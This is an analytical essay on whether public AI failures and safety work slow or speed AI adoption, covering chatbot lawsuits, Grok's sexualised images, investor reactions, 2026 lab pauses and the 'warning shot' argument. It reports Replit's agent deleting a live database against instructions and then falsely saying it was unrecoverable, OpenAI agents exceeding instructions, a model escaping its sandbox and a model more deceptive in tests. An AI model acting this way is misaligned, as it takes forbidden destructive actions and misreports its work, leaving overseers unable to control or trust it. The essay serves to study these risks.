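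Nobody can be sure that either boy would have lived without the chatbot. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, said that a group of reports about young people in 2025 "resist easy causal claims". But the deaths count as visible failures because the families and much of the press attributed them to the chatbots.

Both companies changed their products. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations that November. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Adults can use the same products as before.

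ChatGPT kept growing after the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. It had about 700 million weekly users that month, and OpenAI reported 900 million in February 2026, according to American Bazaar.

Character.AI settled several lawsuits in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December it announced the results of an auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for some legal claims and a licence to some of the intellectual property. The two sums total about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors had valued Character.AI in 2023.

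The deaths probably explain only part of the collapse. Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in August 2024, two months before Setzer's mother sued. The company then gave up some of its youngest customers. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The true number may be higher, since children can lie about their age.

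Even so, the product will probably outlive the company, because the buyer plans to keep the service running if the court approves the sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale because it could hand over children's private conversations, not because they wanted to shut down chatbots. The bankruptcy was a very poor guide to what was happening to AI companions, let alone to AI as a whole.

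### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. In December 2025 all users got tools to make and edit images with Grok, and many used them to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

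*Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that governments around the world protested within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but let it back within weeks. In January, X announced restrictions that stopped Grok's account on X from posting sexualized images, but *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the separate Grok chatbot still produced them when asked.

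Use of Grok rose during the scandal. Reuters put its American market share at 14% in December and 17.8% in January. Those figures are too high, because the January shares of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, leaving none for other chatbots. Apptopia, the research firm that supplied the data, counted more apps in its own monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and put Grok's share of daily users at 12% in December and 15.2% in January. Both sets of figures show a rise of between three and four percentage points.

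An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main cause of Grok's growth, but the non-consensual sexual images it generated may have attracted people too. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Grok's user base "exploded overnight" as people found out how easily they could make such images. In *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, Bell (2026) cites a report that sexual material accounted for well over half of Grok's traffic. Most of the people Grok harmed were not its users, so users had little reason to leave. Apple and Google could have removed Grok from their app stores, and critics pointed out that they had removed other apps for less. Instead, Grok climbed their rankings, as Molla describes in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*.

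Grok did lose users later. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) cites Similarweb figures showing that Grok's daily mobile users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. Its worldwide rank among chatbot apps dropped from second in January to fifth. Its daily users in the United States then fell by another 28% between April and June, according to Apptopia, and those who left were mostly casual users. People disgusted in January would probably have left before April, so more likely causes are the novelty wearing off, tighter limits on images or better rivals. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all overtook Grok that spring, so users were not abandoning chatbots in general.

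The legal consequences are still unfolding. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, accusing them of removing standard safeguards to win users. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). Before its stock-market listing, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI when it bought the company in February.

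### A ban on one use

The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids anyone to sell, supply or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

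European lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, through an amendment that took effect in July. According to the National Law Review, it also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers therefore responded to a notorious harm by banning it, while giving most AI companies more time to comply.

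The ban may do little to reduce even the use it forbids. A day after it took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but this one is hard to enforce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* contrasts fake images with self-driving cars, which a few known companies control and can take off the road. Most fake images are made by anonymous users, who have no permits for a regulator to suspend.

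### An agent that deleted a database

AI agents carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions, so their mistakes can do damage directly. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then falsely reported that he could not recover the data.

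Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated the databases its agent experiments on from those customers rely on. No law followed, and in September investors put $250 million into Replit, which said its annualised revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. Nobody was hurt and Lemkin got his data back, so this was a mild test of whether a failure sets back adoption. But most of Replit's customers were giving its agent the same kind of access, so they had good reason to worry that the same thing could happen to them.

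Businesses can also refuse all AI agents. United Airlines decided in November 2026 to block customers from using them, citing cyber threats, according to The Record.

### What investors do

Several studies have measured how investors react to AI failures. One, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, with larger falls at smaller firms and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy cost firms most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. The larger falls in recent years give some support to fears of a backlash, but a company that loses money this way might test its AI more carefully instead of giving it up.

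Spillover to other firms looks small. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) studied five American firms and found an average loss of 21% at the firm responsible, but only 0.13% over three days across the financial industry. Comparing the percentages is slightly misleading, because an industry worth 160 times as much as the firm would lose about the same amount of money. But with only five firms, a 0.13% loss is very hard to distinguish from chance.

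Investors may have been separating careful companies from careless ones before anything went wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines American companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Shares of companies with low ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance matters, did about four percentage points worse than those of high-scoring companies. The gap came mainly from the social part of the score, which includes data privacy. Analysts' profit forecasts for the two groups did not diverge. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors wanted a higher return for holding shares in careless companies that use AI, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. However, the study covers investors' reaction to the launch of a successful product, not to a failure.

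Bad news about AI can even have a benefit for investors. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks into four kinds and found that share prices did not respond to all four in the same way. It suggests that heavy coverage of misinformation tends to signal clearer rules and less policy uncertainty.

Individual companies can recover completely from an AI failure. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini a year later, and it now has 662 million monthly users, according to American Bazaar.

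### Distrust and use together

Americans became more worried about AI as chatbots arrived, and their use of chatbots has increased since. Pew Research Center tracks both by asking people whether they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and whether they have ever used ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
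| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Worry about AI rose by 15 points before most people had tried a chatbot, then held steady while use nearly doubled. Opinion is no more favorable now. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

Use at work has also grown. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 45% a year earlier. The share using it daily rose from 10% to 16%. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Disappointing returns may hold back the rest more than fear does. Only 37% of companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before.

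Distrust of AI and use of it can rise together because people often distrust it for reasons unrelated to how useful they find it. Someone may worry about jobs, fake videos or AI's effect on her children, and still find that a chatbot writes a good letter. Refusing to use it wouldn't resolve those worries. Employers also have a say in whether people use AI, and software companies add it to products people already have. People can also use a tool they distrust by checking its work or using it only where mistakes do little harm. Similarly, in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people expected an algorithm to make mistakes but still leaned towards applying for a benefit they needed.

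Using AI can also cause distrust. A person who asks a chatbot questions every day will notice more errors than someone who has never tried one. She may trust it less than she did at first and still sensibly keep using it.

### Is growth slowing?

Growth in chatbot apps has slowed in 2026. Apptopia's February brief reported that the market grew by 152% in the year to January, but in September Apptopia reported that yearly growth in daily users had slowed every month since. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Apptopia's August brief, reported that growth in worldwide downloads turned negative for the first time in the summer. In one month, most of the leading apps in the United States lost users.

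The slowdown might be the start of a backlash, but there are more ordinary explanations. People who already have an app don't download it again, students use chatbots less during the holidays, and app counts don't include people who use AI on websites or inside other software. The slowdown began around the time of the Grok scandal, but the scandal is unlikely to have caused it, because Grok itself was gaining users then.

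Fast growth can hide a short setback. At 152% annual growth, use doubles about every nine months. If a failure had delayed adoption by one month, use would have been about 7% lower, and no forecast is accurate enough to detect that. A three-month delay would have lowered use by about 21%, which would be easier to see but still hard to prove. The record therefore rules out a setback of years for chatbots, but not one of weeks.

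### Has any failure been bad enough?

People who expect a backlash can reply that AI has not yet had a disaster like the *Hindenburg*. No general-purpose AI system has killed dozens of people at once in front of cameras, and such a disaster could move governments to act in a way that separate tragedies have not.

The number of deaths can't be the whole explanation, though. The failures that killed Jesse Gelsinger and Elaine Herzberg each caused one death, and Three Mile Island probably killed nobody. If one death was enough to set back gene therapy, as many people believe, then the suicides of several teenagers should have been enough to set back chatbots. Anyone who argues that the chatbot failures were too small should say in advance how large a failure would count. Otherwise, any failure that doesn't slow adoption can be dismissed afterward as too small.

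General-purpose AI has never had a grave failure early in its public life, so we can't learn from its history what one would have done to adoption. Tay and Galactica came early but did little harm. By the time of the lawsuits over suicides, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users with long experience of harmless conversations, and one more failure does little to change the views of people with that experience. Agents that spend money or run equipment may not have the same protection, because most people have much less experience with them.

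Employers and governments were able to restrict chatbots, but they had a lot to lose by doing so, because employers wanted the savings and governments wanted the investment. A failure that directly harmed the people making those decisions could affect adoption quite differently.

### Proposals to halt AI

The broadest restrictions now under discussion mostly address harms that have not happened. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but Congress has passed neither measure.

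On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and, as Claims Journal reports, quote the companies' own leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

The rules that followed actual harm have been much narrower. California regulated companion chatbots after the suicides, and the EU banned sexual images made without consent. Past failures may make the larger fears more believable and so win votes for a halt. But the case for a halt rests on what more powerful systems might do, so it would be much the same if Tay, Galactica and Grok had never existed. If Congress or a court did stop frontier AI, use might fall well below its earlier trend, but it would be a mistake to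 attribute the whole fall to a failure that had recently been in the news.

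## Whether AI safety work slows or speeds AI

Testing an AI system takes time, so safety work slows AI in an obvious sense. It might still speed AI up overall if it prevents failures that would have cost more time. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Safety work makes visible failures less likely.
2. A visible failure would delay the adoption of AI as a whole.
3. On average, the delay avoided is longer than the time the safety work takes.
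4. Faster adoption leads to faster technical progress.

The first three premises are enough to conclude that safety work speeds up adoption, but concluding that it also brings more powerful AI sooner requires the fourth.

### Everyday harms and catastrophes

Much AI safety work aims to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, but the failures that have made the news are of other kinds. A filter for questions about dangerous viruses would not have helped Sewell Setzer, and better protection against the theft of AI models would not have stopped people from using Grok to digitally undress women. If a backlash is most likely to come from everyday harms, the argument supports little beyond ordinary product safety.

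The two kinds of work overlap most for AI agents. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Replit's agent also exceeded its instructions when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database, and the same fault could be catastrophic in a far more capable system. Teaching agents to stay within their instructions therefore reduces both risks.

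The rest of the work on catastrophic risk should be judged by the harm it could prevent, not by the months of adoption gained or lost. If a disaster killed millions of people, a delay in the use of AI would be a tiny part of the loss. People can therefore justify work to prevent such a disaster without claiming that it speeds up adoption.

Safety work can also expose failures. The public learned about OpenAI's misbehaving agents because the company disclosed what they did, and a company that tests less has fewer embarrassing results to publish. But admitting a small incident usually does a company less harm than hiding a serious one, as Cruise found after it omitted from its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

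### One failure and the whole field

The second premise fits the recent record badly. Waymo kept growing after Cruise's crash, and chatbots kept growing after several scandals.

Agents are plausibly more exposed than chatbots were to a setback from one product's failure, because they are less familiar and many of them run on the same few models. But nobody has yet seen one agent's failure set back the rest.

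The premise also doesn't have to be true of most failures. If nine failures in ten cause no delay and the tenth delays AI by a decade, preventing failures could still save a lot of time on average. So the argument depends on how long the delays are as well as how often they happen.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that safety work takes *c* months and reduces the chance of a class-wide failure from *p* to *q*, and that such a failure would delay adoption by *D* months. The work saves time on average if

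(p − q) × D > c

If one month of safety work cuts the chance of a failure from 30% to 20%, the work saves time only if the failure would delay AI by more than ten months. The table applies the same cut in risk to delays suggested by the case histories.

| Reading of the record | Delay from a failure | Average delay avoided | Net effect of one month's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots: a setback too short to detect | 1 month | 0.1 months | 0.9 months lost |
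| Robotaxis after Cruise's crash | 5 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months lost |
| Break-even | 10 months | 1 month | None |
| Gene therapy, lowest estimate | 3 years | 3.6 months | 2.6 months gained |
| Gene therapy, highest estimate | 9 years | 10.8 months | 9.8 months gained |
| Reactors, where Chernobyl's effect faded soonest | 10 years | 12 months | 11 months gained |

The cases most like today's AI are in the top two rows, where safety work loses time. The gene therapy figures are for the number of new trials and include delays with other causes. The reactor figure is too high for regions with a ten-year slowdown, because it counts the slowdown as a complete stop, but other regions took up to thirty years to recover.

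We can also average over the rows. Suppose a failure has a 90% chance of delaying AI by two months and a 10% chance of delaying it by ten years. The average delay is 13.8 months, so a month of safety work speeds AI up by about 11 days on net. Without the small chance of a ten-year delay, the average is two months, and the same work slows AI by 0.8 months on net. Most of the disagreement about the third premise is therefore about whether AI could have a setback like nuclear power's.

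The cut from 30% to 20% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety work reduces the risk. If a failure would cause a three-year delay, a month of safety work makes up for the time it takes by cutting the risk by about three percentage points. If a failure would cause a five-month delay, the cut has to be 20 points. A company may also have to spend a month on each of six successive models to get the same ten-point cut, in which case the work saves time overall only if a failure would cause a delay of more than 60 months.

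The calculation may also come out differently for one company than for the whole industry. Suppose that five companies each account for six points of the 30% risk, that a month of safety work would cut each company's share to four points, and that a failure would delay everyone by three years. A company that does the work alone lowers the total risk by two points, which saves each of the five an average of 0.72 months, less than the month the work took. If all five do the work, each saves an average of 3.6 months, or 2.6 after subtracting the month of work. This is an argument for common rules, because each company would prefer the others to do the work. The argument is weaker if a failure hurts the responsible company most, as it hurt Cruise, because then each company has its own reason to be careful.

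### From use to technical progress

Customers pay for chips and researchers, and investors pay for more of both because they expect more customers, so a backlash that drove customers away would slow research. But a laboratory can use its own models for research without the public, so progress that depends on AI doing AI research could continue even if public use fell. Use and invention can also change separately, as when American companies invented fewer medical implants while surgeons could still fit existing ones.

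The launch of ChatGPT gives some idea of how much adoption matters. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), discussed the launch with critics in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In that discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra would be 2% to 5% of the total.

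Christiano accepted that range. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, by a week or two. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the effect was larger, because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and because the launch had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. When he learned how quickly ChatGPT had gained users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

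These are guesses, but if Christiano is even roughly right, one of the most successful product launches in history moved technical progress by only a few weeks. A class-wide backlash might matter more than a single cancelled launch, because competitors could not step in with their own products. The fourth premise still looks like the weakest of the four, and the argument is more convincing about adoption than about technical progress.

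### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety work has also sped AI up directly, without preventing any failure. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Christiano's post. People pick the answer they like best from several written by a model. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

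Christiano worked on the method because he expected any simple plan for alignment to involve people judging what an AI does. He had considered starting with artificial feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, persuaded him to use human feedback from the start. They and their colleagues published the first results in 2017.

The method also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the method too. A model that doesn't do what its user wants is both an alignment problem and a bad product, so work on alignment also improved the product.

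Critics think developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a mistake, because it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that the effect was small. He argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers written by people, worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

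He also thought the work had been useful, because researchers learn more about the limits of a basic method by building it than by predicting how it will fail, and because harder proposals use many of the same parts. Avoiding RLHF would also have created an *overhang*, in which people underestimate what existing models can do and then catch up suddenly. He compared keeping AI unhelpful in order to slow it down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more.

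Habryka thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He questioned whether the method was an obvious step, because no other laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own version. Anthropic was a weak exception, since many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The evidence people offered at the time was suggestive but not decisive. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano described the improvement as real but modest. One commenter found ChatGPT far better at conversation than the older version, but OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, but that inference relied on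 an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing for safety, because others would have developed the method anyway, or sped up dangerous AI, because they would not have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so his defence succeeds only if having the method early helped safety researchers more than it helped everyone else.

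### Do small speed-ups compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano, argues that even small advances can have large consequences, because if AI improves exponentially, a small early advance compounds and dangerous AI might arrive much sooner.

Commenters pointed out that this doesn't follow from exponential growth. Suppose AI capability doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 10%. The gap in capability grows over time, but AI reaches any later level about 50 days sooner, whether the discovery was made one year or ten years before.

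The worry is more justified if growth is faster than exponential, which could happen if better AI also speeds up AI research. Suppose capability improves at a rate proportional to its square. A 10% increase in capability then removes about 9% of the time remaining, which is nearly 11 months when ten years are left but only about one month when one year is left. In that case, early work such as RLHF could matter much more than Christiano supposed. Nobody in the exchange showed which kind of growth AI follows, and the critics described their graph as an aid to intuition rather than a serious model.

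Holding back research has drawbacks too. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* criticises safety researchers who avoid useful topics or keep their results private for fear of speeding AI up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private by default, and the essay quotes a later admission that it had been too cautious about sharing ideas. If safety researchers withdraw, companies still build AI, but with fewer people involved who worry about it. As a compromise, one commenter suggested waiting for others to publish the ideas they are bound to discover, then working on those ideas openly.

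### What the laboratories gave up in 2026

The opposite view, that safety work slows AI, has become easier to argue because laboratories now delay their own work. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

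OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change of pace to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If all of the company's work needed 20% more computing power, the same chips would do about 17% less work.

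OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September too, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The following week it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive in tests and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month for a new model and got a better one than OpenAI had first planned to release.

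Safety work may not be responsible for all of this lost time. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, so part of the delay came from failures that better containment might have prevented. Some of the pauses that critics count against safety work are therefore evidence that it can save time.

Anthropic's delay is a cleaner example, because no incident prompted it. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei's main reasons, in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were better alignment and tighter security around the model's parameters. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies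 are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader asked whether this was "safety-washing" and whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public promise.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, estimated that a six-week pause at Anthropic would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the model probably understates the delay slightly. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the next training run can start with better methods.

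Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier to improve future models for 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Because the two-week wait applies to every new model, it would therefore delay AI more than a single six-week pause.

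Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The wait doesn't slow research more than this because the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

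All of these figures depend on one model of a process that has not happened yet. The model's builders also want a much longer slowdown, so they have some reason to stress how little the current measures achieve. But the reasoning is sound. A pause in one stage delays AI by less than the length of the pause if the other stages carry on. Critics who add up months of testing and treat the total as time lost are probably overstating the delay, and any calculation of whether a pause saves time overall should use the smaller figure. If a six-week pause delays AI by only three days and cuts the risk of a failure by ten percentage points, it saves time on average as long as a failure would set AI back by more than 30 days. For customers, who might get the next model a full six weeks later, the threshold is over a year.

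### Rules, reactors and distrust

Unlike a voluntary delay, which a company can end when it chooses, a rule can last for decades. People who fear over-regulation of AI cite nuclear power, where they say safety rules made reactors too expensive to build. The record only partly supports this, since costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident.

Katja Grace, a researcher on the risks of AI, draws the opposite lesson from the same history in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists nuclear energy, fracking and human cloning among the valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics has slowed, and takes this as evidence that societies can restrain a technology even when it would be profitable. She also cites American regulators' ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a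 year.

The vaccine ban shows how hard it is to separate delay caused by caution from delay caused by failure. Regulators imposed it after a few children given an experimental vaccine in a 1960s trial developed rheumatic fever. An opponent of regulation can blame the lost decades on caution, and a supporter of safety work can blame them on the failed trial. Both are partly right, since a safer trial might have avoided the ban and a more sensible regulator might have lifted it sooner. Strict rules after a failure therefore support the argument that safety work saves time only if that work causes less delay than the rules it prevents.

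Rules may already slow AI where mistakes do the most harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that safety concerns put strong "speed limits" on AI in areas such as medicine, often through regulation, and that AI will keep spreading slowly there. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, citing a very influential website that had just released an untested update. Both views can be right about different products, because a medical device has to get past a regulator and a chatbot usually doesn't.

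Governments often say that distrust also holds back adoption. In America's AI Action Plan (July 2025), the White House identifies slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, as the obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI. It says critical sectors such as health care are especially slow, for reasons that include distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

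The plan doesn't estimate how much of the delay each cause explains, though the causes call for different remedies. Testing and standards would help if hospitals fear bad software, while removing rules would help if they want the software but can't get permission. Hospitals' experience with electronic records and predictive models suggests that cost and convenience matter more than distrust or rules. Distrust may still hold back particular organisations, but that is a weaker claim than the plan makes.

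In 2020 the European Commission also called lack of trust a main factor holding back wider use of AI, but it used this to argue for the rules that became the AI Act. The Trump administration's plan puts cutting regulation first and recommends a "try-first" culture, though it also supports better ways of testing AI. Even if distrust slows adoption, which approach is better depends on whether rules make people trust AI more and how long companies take to comply with them.

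### Who wants AI to go faster

The claim that safety work speeds up adoption gives the White House and companies selling AI a reason to do more safety work. People who want AI to slow down may see it as a reason to do less. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland goes further than Anthropic and wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to leave time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If safety work made AI progress faster, people who want a slowdown would have to weigh that drawback against whatever danger the work removed.

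In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He opposes a pause because he thinks it is not feasible, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Laboratory employees also called for the ability to control the pace in an open letter that Anthropic endorsed (described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

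Amodei hopes his company's strategy will lead to a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that responsible methods work and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best if the careful company is in the lead, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." A safety-minded company could therefore speed up AI by doing well, even if every one of its tests delayed a product.

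Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's measures are far too weak and wants frontier AI development to stop. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

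Many people want today's AI to spread quickly and more powerful AI to arrive slowly, and these goals are compatible. A hospital can adopt a well-tested diagnostic tool while laboratories delay their next frontier models. Safety work that makes existing products reliable appeals to people with both goals, as long as the extra sales don't pay for faster development of more powerful models. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether this happened with ChatGPT. Some people who want a slowdown would even prefer certain failures to happen, hoping that governments would then act.

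## Whether early AI failures would serve as useful warnings

If visible failures slow AI down, and AI ought to slow down, then preventing small failures removes a useful source of delay. People who say that safety work saves time by preventing a backlash accept the first premise, and campaigners for a pause accept the second. Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on *warning shots*, meaning AI failures bad enough to change policy or practice but small enough to recover from.

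### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make an argument of this kind in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so a kind onlooker would refuse her the chalk.

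They apply the example to AI in four premises:

1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

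It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers call this a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong. They don't extend the argument to every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

In the story, the climber breaks bones in a low fall and goes home. But an AI company whose product fails usually fixes it and carries on. If AI keeps getting more powerful after a small disaster, the large one still follows, and preventing the small one would have saved lives. The argument therefore holds only if the first failure serves as a warning that stops or slows AI development.

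In another of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should save it. The philosophers agree, but point out that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. On their figures, sacrificing the village would save lives on average only if it gave the town more than a 1 in 15 chance of escaping.

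### Three replies

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies and find each difficult. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and switches that cut the power. Each step towards perfect safety is also harder than the last because it requires more precision, whereas doing damage requires none. Developers could use AI to improve safety, but even if safety kept pace with danger on average, one brief lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse than an earlier one.

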